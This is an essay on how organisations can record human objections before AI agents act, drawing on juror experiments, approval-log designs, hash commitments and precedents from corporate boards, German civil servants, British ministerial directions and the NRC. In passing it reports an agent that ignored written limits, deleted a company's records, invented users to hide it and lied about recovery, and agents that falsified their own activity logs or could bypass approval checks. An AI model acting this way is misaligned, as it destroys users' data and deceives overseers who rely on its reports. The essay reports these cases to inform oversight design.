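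Participants in these experiments could blame the AI as much as they liked, but an American jury cannot assign it any fault, because an AI system is not a legal person and the jurors' percentages have to add up to 100. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, one of them about lost data. At first the jurors could divide the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

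Some of the AI's share of the blame went to the deployer, but in 27% to 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some went to the user or the victim. That range is too wide to show how common the problem is. A victim who loses 100,000 dollars usually receives 10,000 dollars less in compensation for every ten percentage points of fault that jurors move to them, and under the strictest American rule a victim with any fault receives nothing.

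### Overruling a machine that was right

Software can also make a reviewer look worse by recording a correct warning that she rejected. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged two invented lawsuits against radiologists. The researchers varied only what participants learned about AI, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one lawsuit, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Participants sided with the patient 56% of the time when the story mentioned no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

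Participants were more lenient when told how often the AI's all-clear was wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, this information cut the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third.

Doctors judge one another in a similar way. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed by her treatment after her doctor had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on the dose. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, 248 German doctors rated accepting the advice at 6.03 on a seven-point scale of reasonableness and rejecting it at 5.31. Members of the public in the United States and Germany also preferred acceptance. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, none of the groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice significantly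 differently. People thus seem to be judged more harshly for rejecting a machine's advice when it agrees with normal practice, though even they scored above the middle of the scale.

The order of work also matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI warning about a brain bleed. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the warning. That fell to 74 of 140 when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again after the warning. The second radiologist had both formed an independent opinion and looked twice, so the experiment cannot show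 which of these reduced the blame. AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, adds that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help the radiologist when the AI misses the problem.

These results matter for any system that stores a person's judgement beside a machine's. Suppose Mara's hospital installs software that flags 400 payments a year as possible fraud, of which 4 are fraudulent. A careful reviewer clears the 396 harmless payments, stops three of the frauds and misses the fourth, a very good forgery. She has been right 399 times out of 400, but an investigator who opens only the entry for the forgery will find a fraud warning followed by her approval. A reviewer at a hospital without the software could miss the same forgery, and her record would contain no such warning.

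A fuller record would protect the reviewer. It would include the software's false alarm rate, which jurors should find relevant if Bernstein's results carry over, and any opinion she formed before seeing the warning. Without these, a reviewer's safest course is to accept every alarm. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says that radiologists already feel this pressure and that it causes unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. Some reviewers can be blamed whichever way they decide. Htin describes social workers who use software to assess families. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child dies, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

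Mara's case reverses the roles, since the agent proposed the payment and she had doubts. None of these experiments tested how people judge someone who rightly disagreed with a machine but gave in. Jurors might sympathise with her for noticing the danger or judge her more harshly for knowing about it. The radiology studies show only that a recorded disagreement can change how people judge the same conduct, by enough to decide a lawsuit.

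### Written limits that an agent ignored

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building software with an AI agent made by Replit. He had set limits on what the agent could do and had written the most important ones in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and made up 4,000 users to hide the damage. It also falsely reported that the data could not be recovered. Huang (2026) retells the story in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, based on a report in Fortune.

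Huang observes that inquiries into such incidents tend to ask who gave the agent too much authority. Here, that would be the user. The criticism has some basis, because Lemkin had kept working with an agent he was beginning to distrust, and it had access to data he cared about. But his limits were only instructions to the model. The harness did not enforce them, and he had no approval prompt where he could have stopped the deletion. This is close to what Elish describes, except that the person blamed is a customer rather than an operator.

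The blame did not fall on Lemkin alone. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin's written limits probably helped him, because they made it implausible that he had wanted the records deleted. They were much less useful against the charge that he should not have relied on the agent at all.

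Approving an agent's actions can leave a user in a worse position than Lemkin's. Huang imagines a log that shows one person's 47 approvals but not what the steps were leading to. Each approval may have been reasonable, but after a disaster all 47 together would look like consent to it.

### Do oversight rules protect the wrong people?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. Green also argues that the promise of a human check creates a false sense of security and makes it easier for an agency to adopt an algorithm that would otherwise seem too unreliable or controversial. When the algorithm then does harm, the agency that chose it and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

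Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. Chiodo and colleagues also worry that a person in the loop can end up protecting a faulty system and keeping it in use.

The experiments on approval prompts support this argument's claim that reviewers miss a great deal, and the ratings Awad and colleagues collected suggest that a monitor draws blame away from the machine. The claim that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt bad systems is harder to establish, because without the rules an agency under pressure to save money might have bought the same system and employed no reviewer.

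One objection to Green is that removing the reviewer may leave nobody to answer for what happens. Elish herself accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice. A reviewer may also be the only person who saw the case before the harm occurred, and even a poor reviewer stops some mistakes. After the crash in Tempe, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars, monitored the operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The NTSB treated all of these changes as improvements and wanted better supervision as well as better engineering.

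Even if somebody must answer for the harm, that person need not be the reviewer. People who read about a car with no human monitor readily assigned blame, and gave the car or its maker their highest blame rating. Such a case may lack a particular person who can explain the decision to use the system. Chiodo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which closer cooperation between a person and a system makes the result easier to explain but makes it harder to say who is responsible. Someone who can only approve or reject an action is the easiest person to name as responsible, so organisations have a reason to prefer a reviewer for this role, even though that person has the least influence over the result.

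Green's proposal and the reply to it are compatible if an organisation names a decision owner for the choice to use an agent, whether or not it also employs reviewers. At Mara's hospital, whoever let one button approve both the change of bank details and the payment would have to explain that choice, even if Mara had spotted the fraud and refused.

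## How would a record of objections made before execution work?

In October 2026, four researchers in Sweden and Britain proposed that organisations record disagreement with a consequential decision before anyone acts on it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, write mainly about the companies that build the most advanced AI models, which decide when to release a model or let its agents run. They want hospitals, banks and ministries that use the models to keep the same record. It has five stages:

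1. who supplied the evidence
2. who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said
3. who made the decision
4. whether anyone could still stop and undo it
5. what happened afterwards

An independent supervisor reads the full record. The public reads a summary that identifies the decision owner and reports whether anyone challenged the decision and how it turned out. Only the supervisor learns who objected, which should protect junior employees, but the record names anyone who overrides a warning. In a small office, people could often guess who objected. If Mara is the only person who reviews payments, her manager will know it was her, so she needs a rule against retaliation more than anonymity. Rosenbacke and colleagues also ask for such a rule, and compare it to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory without being punished.

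After a serious failure, a public review would judge the decision rather than its outcome. Reviewers would check whether people disclosed the evidence and stated their uncertainty, whether somebody answered the warning in writing, and whether the critic suffered for raising it. Judging by outcomes would encourage people to avoid hard cases, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Judging the decision also protects an objector whose fears prove unfounded. But if only failures lead to reviews, reviewers will mostly see overridden warnings that were right. To correct for this, an organisation would also have to review some decisions that turned out well.

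Nobody has tested the proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues illustrate it with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to the dead man's handle on trains, but say these are not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### What agent systems log now

Current advice on logging is mostly about who allowed an action and when. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) adds the prompt the approver saw and a digital signature tying the approver to the specific action. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes recording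 approvals, overrides, corrective actions and escalations.

Official advice in Australia is more general. A standard from the government's Digital Transformation Agency requires logs that support human review, approval and accountability. ASD (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, recommends human approval for high-impact actions and comprehensive logging. Software companies are supplying tools, such as a Microsoft (2026) toolkit that checks an agent's actions against a policy and keeps an audit log that makes altered entries detectable.

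An override is the closest thing to an objection in these lists, but it is recorded only if the person refused. AWS also recommends keeping the reviewer's rationale, which could include doubts, but most people would probably explain only why they approved. The same is probably true of the written justifications that Singapore's framework suggests.

### The procedure for one action

An organisation could assemble a procedure from parts that researchers have already designed. First, the software fixes the recipient, the amount, the account number and any attached file, and computes a hash of them, a short string that changes if any of these details change. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate component that holds the only credential for carrying out the action. Just before execution, this component compares the hash of what the reviewer approved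 with the hash of what is about to run, and refuses to carry out the action if they differ.

Payment regulation already has a similar requirement, officially called "dynamic linking" (*Janus*, 2026). Designers of approval systems also have to consider changes in circumstances. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), somebody approves the payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier. The payment details are unchanged, but the old approval no longer authorises the payment. Each approval also works only once, so an agent cannot use it to pay the same invoice twice.

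The overseer then sees the evidence. The consequence display that Hossain and colleagues tested with volunteers would suit this step. Besides "allowed" and "violation", their monitoring software reports "unknown" when the history of a file or other item is incomplete, so that nobody mistakes missing evidence for safety. In a separate test without volunteers, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations and missed about 13. An overseer who relied on the display in those cases might have seen nothing to object to. A saved copy of the screen would let an investigator see what the display showed. Bindschaedler and colleagues would also save the version of the software that drew the screen, but they note that nobody can later recover evidence the reviewer got elsewhere, such as in a phone call.

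Next, the overseer gives her view before seeing anyone else's. The screen can show facts, such as the old and new account numbers, but it should hide the manager's opinion, colleagues' answers and any risk score, because these may anchor her judgement. If she changes her mind after seeing them, she can add a second statement, and both stay on the record.

The reviewer can agree, object or say that she cannot judge. The third option is for someone who lacks the information or expertise to decide and would otherwise have to guess. Each answer needs a short reason, because if only objections needed one, agreeing would be the easiest way to clear the queue. Sterz and colleagues noticed this problem with reports on overrides. A good reason names a fact that somebody can check, so "The account is in a country where this supplier has no office" is more useful than "looks risky".

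Unlike an ordinary approval, this statement does not release the action. The reviewer described by Bindschaedler and colleagues can approve, edit or reject, and so gives an opinion and a decision in one click. Here the software sends "object" and "cannot judge" answers to a separate decision owner, who has the authority to stop the action and preferably does not benefit from it going ahead quickly. The decision owner must accept the objection or override it, with a written answer to the reason given. If the decision owner does not answer in time, the software sends the question to a second person, and it blocks the action if that person does not answer either. AWS also suggests this fallback when reviewers do not respond.

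Finally, the component that holds the credential checks that the record contains the statement and any required answer, and that the action has not changed. It then executes or cancels the action, and someone later adds the outcome as a new entry. If the decision owner has corrected the account number, the overseer must give a new statement about the corrected payment. Her earlier objection stays in the record, attached to the version she objected to.

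The evidence that this would work covers only the technical parts. Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, and their software rejected artificial workflows in which they had deliberately omitted or misplaced an approval step. They did not compare the design with an approval system in use. The design also covers only one decision-maker per approval, so they did not examine the effect of adding a separate objector and decision owner. They warn that coding agents such as Claude Code usually run commands where they can access the user's credentials. An agent with that access could bypass the component that is supposed to stop it.

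### Proving that the objection came first

A trusted timestamp is better evidence of when an objection was recorded than the date on a file, because whoever controls the computer can change its clock. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) mentions RFC 3161, an internet standard for trusted timestamps. The overseer's software sends a hash of her statement to an outside service, which returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The service never receives the text, but anyone who later has it can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the token.

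An append-only log adds evidence about the order of events. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a version in which each entry has a number and a hash computed from that number, the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If somebody edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and correcting the hash breaks the link to the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could still recompute every later hash. Others could detect this only if someone outside had kept one of the original hashes, so the organisation should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party.

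Checking such a log can be quick. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes. Mara could keep a receipt of about that size to show that her statement was in the log. The organisation can also delete old personal data without breaking the chain, since *aiAuthZ* erases the text and keeps the hashes. But an investigator cannot learn what Mara wrote from a hash alone, so the hospital should keep the text for as long as anyone might need to question the decision.

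A hash commitment lets people prove what they wrote without publishing it at the time. The software computes

c = H(statement, random value),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. It publishes c before execution and keeps the statement and the random value private. To open the commitment later, the overseer reveals both, and anyone can recompute c. She cannot substitute different words, because finding another statement and random value that give the same c is practically impossible. The random value is there to prevent guessing. Without it, a curious manager could hash "I object" and a few other likely statements and see which one matched.

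The hashes can also establish the order without relying on anyone's clock. If the statement includes the hash of the frozen action, she must have completed it after the freeze. If the payment includes c, the statement must have existed before the payment. A SHA-256 hash takes 64 characters in its usual form, which fits in the reference line of a European bank transfer, so the bank's records could contain it.

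All this proves that particular words existed before a particular event. It does not prove that the author believed them or, without a signature, who the author was. An overseer could publish two commitments, one to "I agree" and one to "I object", and later open whichever looked better. The log should therefore accept only one initial statement from each overseer for each action, number any revisions, and require overseers to open every version in an inquiry. A secret statement also cannot stop an action, so the decision owner has to read the text before execution. The commitment is useful mainly for convincing people who were not allowed to read the text at that time.

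An intact log may also be incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. This problem is unavoidable, because if two histories would leave identical records and the agent broke the rules in only one of them, no method that reads only those records can tell which history happened. Signatures do not help, because they cover only the entries somebody chose to write.

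Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain that the agent's harness kept about itself revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28. Likewise, a missing objection may mean that nobody objected or that the software lost the objection before logging it. An outside log that immediately gives the overseer a receipt makes it easier to rule out a lost objection.

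### Which actions need a statement

Suppose an overseer handles 200 actions a day and spends two minutes writing a statement about each. The statements take 6 hours and 40 minutes, most of a working day, before she has checked anything. If she writes statements only about the riskiest 5%, she writes ten, which takes 20 minutes. Checking each of those actions for five minutes adds 50 minutes. If she objects to one action in ten and each answer takes 15 minutes, decision owners spend 15 minutes a day answering objections from the short list, or five hours answering objections from the full list.

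The limit saves time only by leaving 190 actions without a statement, so it matters which ones they are. The Learned Hand formula from negligence law can be adapted to choose them. A statement is worth its cost if that cost is less than

p × q × L,

where p is the probability that the action is harmful, q is the chance that asking for a statement stops a harm that would otherwise go through, and L is the loss. Suppose that two minutes of staff time cost 1 euro and that q is one in five. For ordinary payments, of which one in 20,000 is fraudulent, statements are worthwhile only above 100,000 euros. If one in 500 payments to a newly changed account is fraudulent, the threshold falls to 2,500 euros.

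These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured q. The formula also leaves out the record's value to a later inquiry and the attention each statement takes from the next. But it explains why a change of bank details should trigger a statement even when the payment is fairly small.

An organisation could first ask how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review the action. Dayos, a company that automates office work, used these three questions to sort its internal IT requests, according to IMDA's framework for agents. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes. If Dayos received 200 requests a day and engineers wrote a statement for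 each one in the middle group, they would spend two hours writing 60 statements. Even a sensible division into tiers can therefore leave too many statements to write.

Four conditions would narrow the list further:

- The action would be difficult to undo.
- The expected loss is large, or the action could seriously harm someone outside the organisation.
- The overseer knows, or can find out, something that an automatic rule would miss.
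- Somebody has time to answer an objection before the action must run.

When an action meets the first two conditions but fails either of the others, a statement would be only a formality. The organisation should redesign the task or keep the action away from the agent, as Dayos does with security changes.

Fixed rules should decide which actions are on the list. AWS warns against leaving this to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, since an attacker could plant text that causes the model to rate a dangerous request as safe. The rules should also total the amounts of related actions. Otherwise an agent could split one payment of 180,000 euros into 90 payments of 2,000 euros and never reach the threshold.

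### Standing permissions and the agent register

Most of the other 190 actions would run under standing permissions. Overseers cannot object to each one in advance, but they can object to the permission before anyone grants it. A single statement might then cover thousands of payments, so overseers should spend much more than two minutes on it. AWS advises never approving all future operations of a type without limits. It recommends permissions that are easy to revoke and limited to a specific command, resource or pattern of details. For example, the hospital could let its agent pay existing suppliers up to 2,000 euros, on accounts that have not changed for 90 days, with a daily limit on the total.

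A permission can also cover one batch of work. The Hong Kong company Terminal 3 uses an agent to run its payroll, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. An objection made before the run starts could still change all of it, without anyone having to comment on every salary.

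Bindschaedler and colleagues allow software to reuse an earlier human decision only if the policy is the same, the relevant circumstances match exactly and the original reviewer's authority is still valid. Each reuse creates a new record that links back to the original decision. An investigator can therefore see that Mara agreed only once, to the first invoice in a series, and that the software applied her decision to the next 40.

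An agent's permissions can remain active after the people who gave them have gone. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every running agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, only the permissions that the purpose requires, and an expiry date on which it stops unless somebody renews it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in use, while only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat these figures as rough because a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey. IMDA also recommends a central catalogue of agents and their permissions.

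Renewal gives overseers another chance to object, after seeing what the agent has done. They should not rely on the agent's own account as evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the system that monitored the agent to write the log, because agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations in 2026 falsified records of their own activity.

### Mara's payment under this procedure

At the invented hospital, the change of bank details and the payment of 180,000 euros would now be two separate actions, each with its own hash. The payment cannot run until somebody has settled the change. If the procedure works well, the record might look like this:

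| Time | Who acts | What enters the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | The software | The two frozen actions and their hashes |
| 10:01 | The software | What Mara sees: the old and new accounts, the email that requested the change, and a note that nobody has confirmed it |
| 10:04 | Mara | "Object. The new account came by email and nobody has phoned the supplier." |
| 10:05 | An outside log | The commitment c and a timestamp |
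| 10:20 | The finance controller | "Accepted. I will call the number we had on file before this email." |
| 10:40 | The finance controller | The supplier did not request the change; both actions cancelled |

Now suppose that Mara's manager is the decision owner and overrides her at 10:20 with "The supplier has to be paid today." The money goes to the fraudster, but Mara is in a better position than in the original story, where she kept her objection to herself and approved the payment. This time the manager releases it in his own name. Reviewers judging the decision rather than its outcome would find that he responded to a question about the account by citing the deadline. They would judge him less harshly if he had written that he had just confirmed the account by calling the old number, even if the fraudster had taken over that phone line.

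The request might also be genuine. In that case, the controller calls the supplier, who confirms the new account, and the payment goes out at 10:45. Mara's objection was still reasonable on the evidence she had, and it delayed the payment by less than an hour.

The procedure fails if she writes "Agree. Matches the order" because her manager has already told her that he wants the supplier paid today. The hospital would then have a timestamped, tamper-evident record of a view she did not hold. The software can hide the manager's opinion on the screen, but it cannot stop him from telling her in person.

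### Counting the decisions that changed

An organisation can check whether objections have any effect by counting the decisions that changed after a challenge. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this count more informative than the number of times somebody stopped a system, because frequent stops could mean either alert supervision or poor work earlier on. The count also supplements the override rate that IMDA recommends tracking. If a reviewer rejects a payment and a colleague approves it five minutes later, the rejection is included in the override rate but not in the count of changed decisions.

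Suppose the hospital collects 2,500 statements in a year. Overseers object in 100 of them, and decision owners cancel 12 of those actions and correct another 18, so the count is 30 out of 100. A count of zero could mean that the objections were poor or that decision owners ignored good ones, and an auditor would have to read some of the answers to find out. Managers could inflate the count by making trivial corrections, so it should include only substantial changes, such as those to the recipient, the amount, the timing or the checks made before payment.

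The hospital could also follow up the 70 actions that went ahead unchanged despite an objection. If 5 of them proved harmful, compared with 2 of the 2,400 that drew no objection, the actions with an objection were harmful about 85 times as often. The decision owners should then be much more reluctant to override the next objection.

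## What happened where institutions already put dissent on record?

Company boards, civil services and safety regulators had rules about recorded dissent long before organisations asked people to approve the actions of AI agents. In many American states, the law presumes that a company director who attended a meeting agreed with what the board did. German civil servants must object if they doubt that an order is lawful. Senior British officials ask ministers for a written order before spending money in ways the officials cannot defend. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has two procedures for staff who disagree with its decisions.

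| Procedure | Who has to speak | By when | Effect on the decision | Effect for the objector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directors in many US states | Any director who does not want to count as agreeing | During the meeting or shortly after it | None, if the majority still votes yes | No presumption of agreement, unless the director voted yes |
| German civil servants | Any official who doubts that an order is lawful | Without delay | The superior, then the next one up, must confirm or drop the order | Release from responsibility for a confirmed order, with exceptions |
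| British accounting officers | The official who answers to Parliament for a department's spending | Before the department commits the money | The spending waits for the minister's written order | The minister takes over responsibility |
| NRC non-concurrence | Nobody; staff who wrote or reviewed a draft may object | While the draft is circulating for signatures | Managers must consider the objection before issuing the document | A written response and a ban on reprisals |
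| NRC differing professional opinion | Nobody; employees and contractors may object | After the agency has taken a position | A panel reviews the position and a senior manager decides | A written decision, a right of appeal and a ban on reprisals |

### Company directors who say nothing

Suppose a company's five directors consider a dividend that the company cannot lawfully pay. Three vote for it, one votes against, and the fifth, Nora, says nothing. A year later the company fails, its creditors want the money back, and Nora says she never supported the dividend.

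Under Vermont's *Quorum and voting* statute (Vermont Statutes Online, 1993), a director who is present when the board acts counts as having assented unless she objects at the start to holding the meeting, has her dissent or abstention recorded in the minutes, or gives the person chairing the meeting written notice of it before the meeting ends.

The presumption in the Michigan Legislature's *Business Corporation Act* (1972) is narrower, covering only the matters in section 551, chiefly unlawful payments to shareholders and improper loans to insiders. But it also applies to directors who missed the meeting. They have a reasonable time to file a dissent once they learn what the board did. Directors who attended can file one before the meeting ends or "promptly" afterwards.

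Maryland requires a director who dissents to announce it at the board meeting and also put it on record, according to PocketLaw's *Dissent of director to action of board*, a copy of the state's rule. The director can record the dissent in the minutes, in a written dissent filed before the meeting ends, or in a certified letter posted within 24 hours.

These deadlines make it hard to invent a dissent once a decision has gone wrong, because a bad dividend may take a year to ruin a company and the deadline will have passed by then. Michigan's "promptly" is the most open to dispute. The deadlines do less to make directors persuade one another. In Vermont, a director could hand the chair a note after the vote, when nobody is likely to reopen the matter. Maryland's announcement at least lets the other directors hear that somebody disagrees, although the dissenter need not make it before the vote.

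All three states deny the right to dissent to any director who voted in favour. If Mara's click at the invented hospital had been a board vote, attaching a note to it would not have preserved that right.

A dissenting director therefore has to withhold her vote, which could defeat a proposal if the board is closely divided. If the proposal has enough votes without hers, voting no affects only her legal position, and a cautious director might vote against risky proposals she expects to pass anyway. Board minutes are usually private, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the presumption leads to better arguments or just more careful minutes.

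### German officials who object and then obey

German law gives the opposite answer about someone who objects and then goes along. The rule is section 36 of the law on the status of civil servants, which covers officials of the German states and municipalities. The text in Landesschulamt Sachsen-Anhalt's *Beamtenstatusgesetz* begins by making officials fully and personally responsible for the lawfulness of what they do at work. It then sets out what they must do about a doubtful order:

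1. The official raises the doubt with her superior without delay.
2. If the superior maintains the order and she still has doubts, she takes them to the next superior up.
3. If that person confirms the order, she must carry it out, and she is released from her own responsibility.

For example, an official's superior tells her to issue a building permit although she thinks the law requires another survey. She objects, he insists, and his own superior confirms the order. She must then issue the permit, and if a court later annuls it, her employer cannot hold her responsible for following the order.

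An official has no duty to obey an order, and is not released from responsibility for carrying it out, if the conduct would violate human dignity, or if it would be a crime or an administrative offence and she could recognise it as one. For example, if she destroys a file that she knows prosecutors want, her superior's confirmation of the order does not release her from responsibility. If waiting would be dangerous and there is no time to reach the higher superior, she must carry out the order immediately, and she is released from responsibility on the same terms.

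The duty to object concerns only whether an order is lawful. An official who thinks an order is lawful but foolish has a general duty to advise her superiors, but she cannot use section 36 to pass responsibility up to them. Under the same law, officials must compensate their employer only for intentional or grossly negligent breaches of duty, so she already has some financial protection if she makes an ordinary mistake.

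A director who votes yes loses the right to dissent, while a German official who carries out a confirmed order keeps her protection. The difference makes sense because the director's vote is part of the decision and she is free to vote no. The official carries out a decision somebody else has confirmed, and she would breach her duty by disobeying it. Mara's position is partly like each of theirs, since her click authorised the payment but her manager had told her he wanted it made.

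Section 36 does not require the official to object in writing. She can demand written confirmation of the order, and a prudent official would, because otherwise she may have trouble proving that she objected. The confirmation will name the person who insisted on the order, but it may not include her reasons for objecting.

In *Beamtentum ersetzen durch Beamtenmut*, the sociologist Egger de Campo objects that this system expects courage from officials without rewarding it. She traces the ideal behind the system to Max Weber, who thought that an official should carry out an order he believes wrong as conscientiously as if he agreed with it, and that the person who gave the order is responsible for it. Her main example is Werner Pätsch, an employee of West Germany's domestic intelligence service who made his doubts about its telephone tapping public in 1963. He lost his job, and a court convicted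 him of breaching official secrecy.

The Constitutional Court ruled in 1970 that someone in his position had to approach his superiors first, and that one could presume they would take his concerns seriously. But Pätsch had complained about the influence of former Nazi security men in the service, and its president had belonged to the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary wing. The case predates the current section 36, and a 2023 law now protects officials who report certain wrongdoing through other channels. The case still shows how an internal procedure can fail when the complaint is about the people who must hear it.

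Section 36 creates no central register of objections, so it is hard to know how many unlawful orders superiors have withdrawn or how many officials kept quiet.

### British officials who ask for a written order

The most senior official in a British government department is usually also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends public money. The Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, requires spending to have legal authority (regularity), meet the standards of conduct Parliament expects (propriety), give value for money, and be feasible to carry out as planned. If a minister wants to go ahead with spending that fails any of these four tests, the accounting officer must ask for a written direction.

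The minister can then drop the plan, change it or sign the direction. If the minister signs, the official carries out the decision and is no longer personally responsible for it, although the signature cannot make unlawful spending lawful. The official sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. The papers then normally go to the Public Accounts Committee. Departments now usually publish the exchange of letters, sometimes after a delay for reasons such as commercial confidentiality.

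There are only a handful of ministerial directions in most years, but there were well over a dozen in 2020, when the government was setting up emergency schemes during the pandemic. One of them covered Eat Out to Help Out, which subsidised restaurant meals. The head of the tax authority, Jim Harra, asked for a direction because he could not show in the usual way that the scheme would be worth its cost, and the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, directed him to proceed. An official who requests a direction for this reason is telling Parliament that he is uncertain, not necessarily that he thinks the minister is wrong.

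A stronger disagreement concerned the Pergau dam in Malaysia. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the senior official responsible for overseas aid, objected to spending £234 million on it because there were much cheaper ways to generate the electricity. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him to pay. Two years later the National Audit Office reported on the project, and a campaign group, the World Development Movement, took the government to court. In 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful because the project was so uneconomic that the law on development aid did not cover it.

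Lankester's objection did not stop the dam, which the government kept funding from outside the aid budget. But it gave Parliament and the court evidence from the time of the decision that ministers had known about the economic case against the project. He had objected to waste, and the court found a legal defect that he had not relied on. An objection can therefore help a later inquiry even if it misses the fault that turns out to matter most.

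The published directions are a poor guide to how often officials change ministers' minds, because they cover only cases in which the minister went ahead. If a minister abandons a plan after hearing that the official would need a direction, there is no direction to publish. A year with no published directions could mean that ministers gave way every time or that no official dared to ask for one.

### How staff object at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

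Of the four, the NRC's procedures are the closest to a record of prior objections, with reasons and a reply. The differing professional opinion programme dates to about 1976, according to NRC documents, and apparently began after technical concerns had become public. Staff use it to object to positions the agency has already adopted. Since 2006, they have also had the non-concurrence process, which they use for documents still in draft.

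An NRC document normally circulates among the people who contributed to it or reviewed it, and each signs to show agreement. Under NRC (2020), someone who disagrees must usually first try to resolve the disagreement by talking to colleagues and managers. If that fails, she can record a non-concurrence and explain her reasons on a form, normally within five working days. Her supervisor adds comments, a coordinator gathers responses, and a manager above the person who will sign the document approves the reply. The agency cannot issue the document until the required steps are complete. Managers may not hold her accountable for the delay, and the rules forbid managers and colleagues from retaliating.

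The process is voluntary. An employee who disagrees can instead ask to be removed from the list of people whose agreement the document needs. Her signature block then disappears from the official copy, although her supervisor is supposed to tell the others that she disagrees. A reader who sees only the signatures would think that everyone consulted had agreed.

A successful objection can also disappear from the document. If managers make a change that satisfies the objector and she then signs, the official copy is supposed to leave out the earlier disagreement. This is reasonable because everyone now agrees with the document, but anyone counting objections from the finished documents would miss the ones that worked.

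An employee who is still dissatisfied after the document comes out can file a differing professional opinion. A panel examines it and a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top operating official. Staff can also file anonymously, which would be difficult in the non-concurrence process because everybody knows who was asked to sign.

### Few objections, and records that auditors could not find

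The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) found 20 non-concurrence forms from March 2007 to March 2010, or about seven a year. There may have been more, because managers had no complete list. A search under the label that staff were supposed to use turned up only seven forms, and the auditors found others through different searches and interviews. An inquiry could therefore miss an objection even if it was written down at the right time.

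The auditors interviewed 43 participants, including 17 objectors. They concluded that the process was valuable and generally worked as intended, but 70% of those interviewed misunderstood their own rights or duties. Some managers filled in forms on behalf of objectors. About three-quarters thought the instructions for handling objections were incomplete. The programme for differing views had a budget of $3,000 that year, and the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff ran both formal procedures.

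People also disagreed about what the process was for. Some objectors thought it had succeeded if management considered their view, while some of the managers who signed the documents thought it was enough that somebody had raised an objection. These managers could read an objection, sign the document unchanged and sincerely regard the process as a success.

Differing professional opinions were rarer still. In November 2014 the NRC counted 28 since 2004. It had decided 24 of them, and one objector had withdrawn theirs. The agency makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year, so staff formally challenged only a tiny fraction of them after they were made.

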